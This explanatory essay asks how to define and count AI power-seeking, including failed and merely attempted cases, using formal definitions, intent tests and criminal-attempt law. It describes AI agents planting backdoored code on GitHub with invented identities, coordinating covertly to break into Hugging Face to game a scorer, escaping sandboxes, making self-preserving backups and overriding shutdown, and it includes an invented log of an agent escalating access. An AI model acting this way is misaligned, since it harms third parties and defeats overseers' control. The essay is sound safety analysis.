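# Should failed and attempted power grabs by AI count as power-seeking?

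## What outcome-based definitions count and what they leave out

In writing on AI safety, power-seeking is conduct by which an AI system gains or keeps power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals through resources, access, influence or freedom from being stopped. The idea is central to the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, and for a long time it was mostly theoretical. By 2026 testers were describing real systems that tried, sometimes successfully, to get into other people's computers. Anyone who records such events or treats them as warnings has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as power-seeking.

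In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable AI models, was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated company networks. Agents are AI systems that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, each run being one agent's attempt at one task. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs went outside the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the 19 as part of one sustained effort.

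That agent was trying to take control of a machine inside the exercise. It had wrongly concluded that it could do this by infecting a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted a change with hidden malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and the maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no real-world harm.

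Was the agent seeking power when it tried to gain unauthorized access and deceived people along the way, even though it failed?

### Two families of definition

Under an outcome-based definition, an AI has sought power only if its conduct gave it more power. Under an attempt-based definition, an AI has sought power if its conduct was aimed at gaining or keeping power and went beyond preparation, whether or not it succeeded. AISI's agent sought power under the attempt-based definition if it was really aiming to control a machine and such control counts as power. Under the outcome-based definition, it did not seek power, or only barely did.

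The agent failed, but along the way it opened GitHub accounts and email addresses. AISI also found that one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and that later agents found and used them. Accounts provide a small amount of access, so under a strict outcome-based definition the agents did gain a little power, though not the power they were after. In practice, such a definition needs a threshold below which gains are too small to count, and setting that threshold is a judgement.

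Outcome-based definitions leave out preparatory steps and abandoned plans as well as blocked attempts. A preparatory step makes a later attempt possible or easier but doesn't begin it. For example, AISI's agent researched the project's maintainers before it approached them, and if it had stopped there, an outcome-based count would show nothing. An abandoned plan is a plan, or an attempt already begun, that the AI drops before completing it. Safety engineers use the term "near miss" for an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. The term fits the GitHub episode well enough, but it is defined by harm, and harm and gains in power don't always occur together, as discussed below.

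"More power" is also ambiguous. It could mean more than the AI had before, or more than it would have had if it had acted differently. An AI that stops its operators from shutting it down keeps its power but gains none, so its resistance counts only on the second reading. The second reading is better, because a central concern is that an AI will keep power that people want to take back.

### Carlsmith's efforts and his trillion dollars

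Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a version of the argument for catastrophe that later writers still treat as a leading one. He uses an attempt-based definition, in which misaligned power-seeking consists of "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, where the efforts arise from problems with the system's objectives. His examples are all things a system might be *trying* to do, whether or not it succeeds: break out of a contained environment, hack, impersonate humans, mislead them about its goals, or coordinate illicitly with other AI systems. AISI's agents did several of these things, although whether the fault lay in their objectives is open to dispute.

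Carlsmith also gives an example of harm without power-seeking. An AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly. But the system has not tried to gain or keep power, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it much less dangerous. It would have been seeking power if it had hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

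He assigns a probability to each of the six premises in his argument, and the fourth introduces outcomes. It states that some deployed AI systems will seek power in unintended and *high-impact* ways. He suggests a threshold for high impact of more than 1 trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 dollars, from all such systems together. A failed attempt can fully meet the definition of power-seeking and still add nothing towards this premise. AISI's agent caused no known damage, and it was being tested, not deployed.

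A failed attempt usually doesn't count toward the fourth premise's trillion-dollar threshold, but the threshold is a collective total, so an attack that did a lot of damage before it failed would add to it. The threshold also measures damage rather than power gained. An AI that quietly took over a company's servers and broke nothing would have succeeded completely but added nothing to the total. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about how bad the effects of power-seeking will be, not an outcome-based definition of it. The underlying definition depends on effort.

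Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument for catastrophe, also describes power-seeking agents as "aiming to acquire power" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He says the argument requires that agents will pursue power to a degree that, *if successful*, would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few pursue control of the world. Thorstad's test ranks attempts by what would happen if they succeeded, so it can distinguish larger failed attempts from smaller ones. By that measure, the GitHub attempt was serious but very far from catastrophic. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have compromised the project's developers and people who later downloaded the software.

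### Turner's definition and the gamble that fails

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known mathematical treatment, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Informally, an action seeks power if it "leads to states where the agent has higher power". Read literally, this informal definition is purely outcome-based and excludes every action that failed to lead to such states. The paper's formal definition differs in a way that determines how to treat failed attempts.

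They work with a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to the next state. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. For any goal and any starting state *s*, there is a best achievable total of future rewards, *V\**(*s*), with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, over many different goals:

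POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In a simple case, each state's reward is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states, and remain in the better one, gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. Having the second option therefore adds 1/6 to the agent's power.

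Action *a* seeks more power than action *b* when the *expected* power of the state that follows *a* is at least as great as that of the state that follows *b*. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, taken here at the time the agent acts. A gamble that fails still counts as seeking power because the definition uses this expected outcome rather than the realised outcome, which is the power the AI in fact gained.

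Suppose an agent has power of 1 and can take an action with a 10 percent chance of raising it to 21 and a 90 percent chance of changing nothing. Its expected power after the action is 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1 = 3, compared with 1 if it does nothing. Under Turner's formal definition, the action therefore seeks more power than inaction, whether or not it succeeds. If a hundred agents each took this action once, an observer using that definition would record a hundred cases of power-seeking, while an observer counting realised outcomes would expect to record about ten.

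So Turner's formal definition is not outcome-based in the sense defined above. It is not attempt-based either, because it does not refer to what the agent was trying to do, and an action that raises expected power by accident qualifies just as a deliberate scheme does. Because the comparison is "at least as great", two actions with equal expected power each count as seeking more power than the other, which would be awkward in an incident register, though it does no harm in a proof. Thorstad makes the related complaint that an agent in Turner's sense seeks to be in a better position to achieve its goals, which is equally true of an agent whose goal is to save the whales. He is right that the definition alone cannot separate alarming cases from innocent ones. For example, an AI that does its job well, and is given more computing power by its operators as a result, has also raised its own expected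 power.

The numbers 1 and 21 also depend on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that a sufficiently lopsided set of goals gives the greatest power to the shutdown state itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without averaging over goals. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. On the simplest of his definitions, position A gives more power than position B if the agent could do everything from A that it could do from B, and more. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe position or risk a bad outcome for the chance of a stronger position. If the stronger position widens the agent's range in every direction, and the risk is small enough, any agent that maximises expected utility and cares which outcome it gets will accept the risk. Some of these agents will end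 up with the bad outcome, even though they took the same gamble for power as those that succeeded.

Because Tarsney's simplest definition is cautious, it often can't be used to decide whether the gamble itself is a gain in power. Every plan that includes the gamble carries at least the gamble's probability of the bad outcome, so it can't reproduce a safe plan that avoids that outcome. Neither option then includes the other. Turner's average always produces a ranking, but the quality of that ranking depends on the choice of goals behind it. Tarsney also argues that free information never narrows an agent's range and may widen it, which would make even the agent's background research on the maintainers a possible, if tiny, gain in power. A formal definition is unlikely to settle where a gain begins.

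### Why one might count realised outcomes only

There are good reasons to count only the power that AI systems have actually gained, and not expected or attempted gains.

Outcome-based definitions rely on facts that can be checked. The maintainer, GitHub and AISI could each confirm whether the GitHub project accepted the malicious code. The chance that the project would have accepted it on another day is a matter of opinion, and so, to a surprising extent, is what the agent was trying to do. AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it treated the situation as a fictional test, and described its findings so far as mixed. The institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), is no more definite. Someone who counts outcomes does not need to determine what the agent intended or understood, or whether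 it has a mind.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of when to blame a system's behaviour on its objectives rather than on its competence or something else. He suggests that, if necessary, one could drop the talk of alignment and look at catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. This concession is about causes, not outcomes as such, but it gives outcome-based definitions some support, because his definition of power-seeking relies on the same distinction between objectives and other causes, and a definition that counts outcomes does not need it.

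Outcome-based definitions also apply easily to different kinds of systems. Testers can look for a language model's attempts in its transcripts, because it writes down much of its reasoning, but another system may leave no such record. Even with transcripts, the number of attempts found depends on how thoroughly testers search. AISI first noticed unusual network traffic, then searched all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert readers. A less careful tester would have found fewer attempts by the same agents, which might have made the agents look safer. A capable system might also conceal its gains in power, but a large gain is difficult to overlook for long.

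Realised gains are also hard to inflate. AISI warned that its 19 cases were not separate incidents. A single campaign against one project could count as one attempt or a dozen, depending on how one divides the conduct, but it gave the agent control of no machines under either count. An organisation that wants an alarming or reassuring figure therefore has less room to manufacture one.

The strongest argument for outcome-based definitions is probably simpler than these practical points. People fear that AI systems will come to hold power over them, and nobody has yet lost control of anything because of a failed attempt.

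### Luck and the quality of the defences

An outcome-based definition can classify the same conduct differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. Until the student read the code, everything AISI's agent had done was compatible with success. SC Media reports that the student began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts argued with him. He did not know that an AI agent was behind both, and he confirmed his conclusion by running the code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. A less stubborn person might have let the matter drop. An outcome-based definition would then have classified the agent's conduct differently, even though the conduct and the agent's disposition to behave that way would have been the same.

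AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which would have been less reliable than a technical barrier against a more capable agent. On the day the institute published, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testing bodies had found models trying to compromise outside systems in the previous month, sometimes successfully. A definition that counts only realised outcomes would include the successful attempts and omit the others, though all of them are evidence about how such models behave.

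Differences in defences distort outcome counts more than luck does, because luck averages out over many cases. Suppose agents make 100 attempts to gain unauthorised access in one year and reviewers stop 80 of them, so 20 succeed. The next year agents make 200 attempts, but reviewers have improved and stop 95 percent, so 10 succeed. The number of successes halves even though the number of attempts doubles. The second year was safer in terms of how much power AI systems gained, but a developer who used the count to judge whether its agents had become more inclined to seek power would reach the wrong conclusion. For the same reason, outcomes can be compared across systems only when those systems faced similar obstacles, which is rare outside controlled tests.

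Using expected outcomes removes the effect of luck, but the result still depends on how well the system is defended. In the earlier gamble, success would raise an agent's power from 1 to 21. Suppose operators respond to failure by cutting its power to 0.5. This assumption is mild, since AISI ended all of its evaluation runs within an hour of the alert. With a 10 percent chance of success, expected power is 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.55, still well above the 1 that comes from doing nothing. With a 2 percent chance, it is 0.91. The two options are equal when the chance of success is 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. If better defences push the chance below that, an agent making exactly the same attempt no longer seeks more power than an idle one under Turner's definition.

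Expected outcomes lack much of what made realised ones attractive. The 10 percent in the example is stipulated. Nobody has a comparable number for the GitHub attempt, and "narrow" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Turner's probabilities also describe the actual environment, whereas AISI's agent acted on the mistaken assumption that the infected project would lead it to its target. Someone who wants to classify the agent's conduct by what it was doing, rather than by its odds or its result, has to look at its aim.

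## Deciding whether an event was an attempt to gain power

Counting attempts requires a test for whether an agent was trying to gain power. The test has to use records of what the agent did, because the agent's own account can't be relied on. An event can be an attempt to gain power only if the conduct was uninstructed, it was aimed at something, and that aim was power or a means to power. The person classifying the event can check these conditions in order and stop at the first one that fails. They run roughly from easy to hard, because instructions are usually on file, an aim has to be inferred, and the last condition depends partly on how one defines power.

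### Whether anyone asked for it

Conduct is uninstructed if nobody with authority over the agent asked for it or allowed it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox during a test and sent a message to the researcher in charge. The user in the test had told the model to try to escape and to send the message, so the answer to the first question, whether the conduct was uninstructed, is no. The escape is good evidence that the model could break out of that sandbox, but it is no evidence that the model was inclined to.

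Anthropic added that the model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. The other two questions apply to the posting separately from the escape. It probably fails the last one, because publicising its success gave the model no obvious resources, access or protection.

A request authorizes only what was asked for, not everything an agent does while carrying it out. AISI's instruction to attack simulated networks, for example, did not authorize its agents to attack a real open-source project. Cases are harder to judge when the instructions strongly emphasize a goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, told them that nothing else mattered, and then let them find out that their developers wanted something different.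 Models sometimes took an unethical step, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Nobody had asked for that step, so it was uninstructed, but the researchers had come close to asking for it. A record of such an event should note how strongly the instructions emphasized the goal, because strong emphasis makes the event weaker evidence of how the model behaves without it.

### Why an attempt needs an aim

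In English law, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill. A death shows that a killing took place, whatever the killer intended, but when nobody has died, only the person's aim makes the act an attempted killing rather than some other crime. Philosophers mostly treat trying in the same way. For example, a driver who skids and just misses a pedestrian hasn't tried to hit anyone.

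It is difficult to define an AI system's aim without assuming a human mind. One approach starts from the definition of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Applied to power, the test is whether the agent would have acted the same way if the action had made no difference to how much power it had. If so, power was not its aim.

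Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a comparison of the agent's options. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a′* something else it could have done, and *o* the outcome in question. EU is expected utility, meaning how well the agent expects to do by its own goals. The agent intended *o* if, for some *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′* with *o* guaranteed)

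and if no smaller part of *o* would have been enough to make that true. In words, once the agent is sure of the outcome anyway, it has no remaining reason to prefer the action. The full definition covers whole policies, which are rules for acting in every situation, and the particular circumstances in which each outcome occurs, but the idea is the same.

Suppose an agent has to finish a data analysis and finds a credential, such as a password or access key, for a larger server. The agent values finishing at 10 and expects a 90 percent chance of finishing with the server and a 20 percent chance without it. The time and risk of taking the credential subtract 1. Taking it is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and leaving it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent takes it. If an administrator let the agent use the server whatever it did, leaving the credential alone would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which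 is more than 8. The agent would then leave the credential alone, so when it took the credential, it intended to gain access.

Taking the credential also adds a line to a security log. If the log would contain that line anyway, leaving the credential would still be worth only 2, so the log entry is a side effect. Grouping it with the access doesn't change this, because the access alone explains the action.

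In a variant of this case, the agent copies a folder of settings because it needs them for the analysis. The folder happens to contain the credential, but the server would not help with the task. Copying the folder would still be worth 8, and leaving it alone would still be worth 2, even if the agent were guaranteed to have the credential. The security log could be identical in both cases, but only the first agent was trying to gain access.

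The simple counterfactual test also goes wrong when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb at a table where two people will have lunch. He wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still have planted the bomb if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so the simple test wrongly finds that he intended neither death. They propose finding the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action, and treating every outcome in the set as intended. Suppose a credential gives an agent a dataset worth 4 and computing power also worth 4, and taking it has a downside of 1, so that taking it is worth 7. If the agent were guaranteed just one of these benefits whatever it did, leaving the credential would be worth 4, and it would still take it. It would leave the credential only if it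 were guaranteed both, which would make leaving worth 8, so it intended to get both. Finding that an agent would have taken the credential without the extra computing power therefore doesn't rule out that it wanted the computing power.

Whether the attempt succeeds doesn't affect this test, because both sides of the comparison are the agent's own estimates. Ward and colleagues adopt two requirements from earlier work on intent in algorithms, that intent must not depend on success and that an unlikely result can still be intended. Under Turner's definition, better defences could stop a long-shot gamble for power from counting, but here it still counts if the agent still makes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hesitate over long odds, since it seems strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win 5 million dollars, and they suggest "hopes" instead. The distinction hardly matters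 for counting attempts, because the buyer is still trying to win.

### Reading an aim from behaviour

Nobody can look up an agent's utilities as the example did. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the test that uses behaviour alone. If B(*s*) is what the agent does in situation *s*, then the agent intended *o* when

B(*s*) ≠ B(*s* with *o* already guaranteed)

again with *o* as small as possible. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. In training the coin had always been at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of one agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin had not been its aim, although for the whole of training it had looked like it. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course,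 and did intend to get the coin.

They also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but kept steering if the user said "apple". Another of their trials was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The same problem will arise when applying the test to power. Telling an agent that it already has administrator access may also suggest to it that somebody is watching how it uses that access.

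The behavioural test is also easy to pass, arguably even for a thermostat. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts to changes in its environment may count as having intent under the test, and they consider it more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent.

Investigators usually arrive after the event and have to rely on less direct evidence. If an agent persists after being blocked, that suggests an aim, though a program stuck in a loop also persists. A change of tactics is more informative. If an agent tries several routes that all lead to the same machine, the machine was probably its target. If it drops the machine as soon as an easier way to finish its task appears, the machine was only a means. Concealment is evidence that the agent acted as though someone would probably object. AISI's agent hid its malicious code and used invented identities,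 which makes an innocent mistake hard to believe, but people and programs can also hide conduct that has nothing to do with power.

Models sometimes state their aim outright in their written reasoning, but that reasoning is incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues cite work in which researchers slipped models a hint to the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but in their reasoning they acknowledged relying on it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. A transcript that never mentions access or control is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't seeking them.

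Control conditions come closest to showing whether the agent would have acted the same way if it had no power to gain. Suppose testers leave a credential where an agent will find it. In 100 runs, the credential opens a large pool of computing power, and the agent takes it 30 times. In another 100 runs, the agent can see that the account is closed and the credential useless, but still takes it 28 times. Access to computing power then explains very few of the cases, and most come from a habit of copying whatever the agent finds. If the agent took the useless credential only 2 times, access would explain most of the cases. A third set of runs, in which the agent already has the computing power, would provide another check, because the credential would again add nothing. Such controls are easy to run in a laboratory, but a real-world incident happens once and has no controls.

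### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers got into its servers and private data.

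ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible as set. Agents on the message board had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find data there showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI was using no such scorer, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Their mistake doesn't make the attack any less purposeful, because an intention depends on what the agent believes.

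The agents were not instructed to carry out the attack. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and the investigators found that many agents acknowledged Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that the target was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least one agent declined to join. However, agents also gave each other assignments on an unauthorised message board, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. An agent doesn't gain authority over another by posting on such a board, so these assignments cannot excuse the attack as a whole, but they could affect the classification of an individual agent that only did what another agent told it to do.

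Early accounts cast doubt on whether the agents were trying to gain power. Fortune (2026) concluded in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. OpenAI had disclosed that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's analysis concluded that the agent had not been trying to break things. The later investigation contradicts Fortune's claim about what the AI knew. The other claims may well be right, but they don't settle whether the agents were trying to gain power, because an agent that breaks into a server to read a file intends to get in even if it intends no damage. By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which concerns whether the agents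 followed their instructions and leaves their aim open.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the peak hour and label every motive each had expressed. By these labels, 97 of the 100 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Another 25 labels were for direct assignment by another agent or a division of labour, and 21 were for helping peers. When the AI readers had to name one main motive for each participant, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", though they did not have time to check the labels in detail.

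### Whether access for a task is power-seeking

On one view, the agents were cheating, which had little to do with power. A student who breaks into a professor's office to find out how an exam will be marked has committed burglary, but few people would say the student was seeking power over the university. Power is useful for many goals, whereas most of these agents wanted one kind of information for one purpose.

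Later events fit this reading. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the targets in its own test. When other agents looked and found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. This is about as close as the incident comes to a control condition, but it involves only one agent. The other agents' interest is harder to judge because many agents stopped running at the same time, probably for outside reasons.

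This view also keeps the definition of power-seeking from becoming too broad. More resources help with almost any task, so if every useful acquisition counted as power-seeking, the term would no longer distinguish behaviour that is worth worrying about. An agent that downloaded a software library on its own initiative would count, because the library increases what it can do, yet Summerfield and colleagues mention this as an ordinary example of autonomous behaviour.

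On the opposing view, an agent that seeks power only to complete a task is still seeking power. People worried about power-seeking because power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with ordinary goals would pursue it. Hardly anyone expected AI systems to want power for its own sake. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. If it resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee, it intends to stay on just as much as it intends to deliver the coffee. Carlsmith's electrical grid system would likewise be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers merely to plan its deliveries. A definition that excluded access whenever the agent wanted it for a task would exclude nearly every case that people were worried about.

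The agents also did more than look for one document. They spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure and shared stolen credentials. One of them, in the investigators' paraphrase, reasoned that "generic capabilities could be useful for my peer community". By 13 July agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but the investigators don't know what, if anything, they used it for.

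The second view is stronger. It does risk counting too much as power-seeking, but the first question removes most of that risk. An agent with general permission to install software isn't acting against anyone's instructions when it downloads a library, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers knew that nobody had allowed them to. The exam analogy still shows that attempts differ in degree. Someone who takes a key to read one file has sought less power than someone who collects keys in case they prove useful, and a good record would include that difference.

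How many of the 100 agents in the sample count as seeking power depends on the rule. Nearly all would count if unauthorised access of any kind were accepted as a means to power. If the rule required an interest in wider infrastructure or credentials, 66 would count. If it required seeking power as an end in itself, there might be none, since every common motive on the list relates to the test or to the other agents taking it.

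### Lessons from ape language

All of this relies on people, or AI systems working for them, inferring aims from transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that researchers have been doing this badly when they study scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many researchers took such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all the interactions between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange, which was consistent with Nim signing more or less at random until food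 arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on AI. Researchers report striking anecdotes without saying how often the behaviour occurs, leave out control conditions that could rule out more ordinary explanations, and describe models with words such as "understand" and "willing" that assume what the research is supposed to establish. In one of their examples, researchers have treated overriding a shutdown command as a proxy for power-seeking. One report describes models that were interrupted partway through a series of maths problems and told to shut down, and that sometimes overwrote the command. The models may have been protecting themselves or finishing the maths. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

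Summerfield's critics can fairly reply that a single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, which may be the most important thing to know about a rare and dangerous event. But such a case is much better evidence that an agent broke into a server, which few people dispute, than of why it did so. The objection to mental language is easier to answer. Ward and colleagues define intention through choices and behaviour, so one can say that an agent aimed at access without saying that it wanted anything in the human sense. However, their behavioural test involves changing the situation and watching what happens, so anyone who relies on it has accepted Summerfield's demand for controls.

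The Hugging Face investigation partly answers the objection that the evidence is anecdotal. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe covered the great majority of the relevant agents, and they reported counts as well as quotations. The behaviour also arose without anyone designing a scenario to produce it. But they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of that model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The figure of 97 in 100 is therefore a count of what one AI system saw in the agents' reasoning, with no control condition for comparison.

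To learn what the agents were after, testers could still rerun the exercise in a closed copy of the same environment and tell half of the agents exactly how the scorer works. If those agents left the simulated company alone, the aim was information about the scorer. If they still broke in and collected credentials, wanting that information does not fully explain the break-in. Nobody will run such a test for most real incidents, and a register of attempts should then allow an entry between yes and no, such as "uninstructed conduct, aim not established".

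## Where preparation ends and an attempt begins

An agent may aim to gain power without being told to, yet get no further than a plan. The path from first thinking of gaining power to having it can be divided roughly into seven stages, and AI systems have reached all of them.

1. Considering: the agent weighs a course of action without settling on it. At least one agent in the Hugging Face incident stopped here and declined to join the attack.
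2. Planning: the agent works out what to do. Other agents in that incident divided up the work on their message board.
3. Looking for a way: the agent searches for weak points or studies its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent called OpenClaw that, from inside a sandbox, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.
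4. Acquiring means: the agent obtains something that it could use later. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, a simulated test led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to think it was running on a machine outside the company. It made backups to ensure its own survival.
5. Beginning: the agent starts to carry the plan out. In AISI's hacking tests, according to another report by The Decoder, models attacked systems outside their assigned target, including the system that hosted the model itself.
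6. Completing without success: the agent does everything it meant to do and fails anyway, as when AISI's agent submitted malicious code on GitHub and the maintainer refused it.
7. Succeeding: the agent gets what it was after. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises.

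The stage alone doesn't settle whether there was an attempt. OpenClaw's discoveries would be useful to an agent that meant to deceive its operators, but they aren't evidence that OpenClaw meant to. The break-ins in the last example were real, but Anthropic later explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, counts four such incidents and traces them all to one outside partner's misconfiguration, which left the models connected to the real internet. In its first disclosure, Anthropic said that none of the models had deliberately tried to escape. At least at the outset, they were trying to attack simulated targets.

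### Four legal tests applied to one log

Criminal courts have long had to separate preparation from attempt, because they generally punish attempts but not preparation. *§ 27.02 GENERAL PRINCIPLES*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, divides crime into stages and places the start of an attempt at the fifth, when conduct has passed preparation. This doesn't define where preparation ends, and courts have tried several ways to decide that.

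The last-act test is the strictest. The accused must have taken the final step, which would complete the crime unless something outside their control intervened. In 1859 the Supreme Court of California took this view in the case of a man who had declared he would marry his niece and eloped with her. The court held that he had only prepared for an incestuous marriage.

Under the dangerous-proximity test, which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes championed, a court weighs how near the conduct came to success, how likely success was, and how grave the crime would have been. The unequivocality test is met only if the conduct, taken by itself, shows beyond reasonable doubt what the person intended, regardless of how near it came to success. A confession or a diary can't make up for ambiguous conduct.

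The newest of the four comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adopt or adapt. Section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The Code's examples include scouting the place, entering a building unlawfully, and possessing tools specially designed for the crime. None of these counts automatically, but if one strongly corroborates the purpose, a judge can't rule that it is insufficient as a matter of law. According to the same textbook's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, courts applying the Code look at what the person has already done, whereas under the common law they looked at what remained to be done. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong adds that this makes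 convictions more likely, because acts that other tests might treat as preparation count as substantial steps.

Suppose an agent is compiling a report on disk use. Its instructions are to stay inside a sandbox, and it lacks permission to read some of the company's servers. The log below is invented.

| Time | What the agent does | Stage | Test first met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Writes that an administrator account would get round the missing permission, and that it may not leave the sandbox | Considering | None |
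| 10:04 | Writes a plan to find a way out, take an administrator's key and create an account | Planning | None |
| 10:07 | Searches the sandbox's settings and finds a folder on the host machine that somebody left open by mistake | Looking for a way | Substantial step |
| 10:11 | Writes a script to create an administrator account in a former employee's name | Acquiring means | Unequivocal conduct |
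| 10:15 | Opens the folder and copies the key | Beginning | Dangerous proximity, if the harm would be grave |
| 10:18 | Logs in to a server with the key | Beginning | Dangerous proximity, for lesser harm |
| 10:19 | Sends the command to create the account, which the server rejects | Completing without success | Last act |

Under the last-act test, the attempt doesn't begin until 10:19, after the agent has copied a key and used it to enter a server. The dangerous proximity test puts the start earlier, but how much earlier depends on what the server holds or controls. Copying the key is probably enough if the server controls the company's most capable AI models, while even logging in may not be enough if it holds nothing sensitive.

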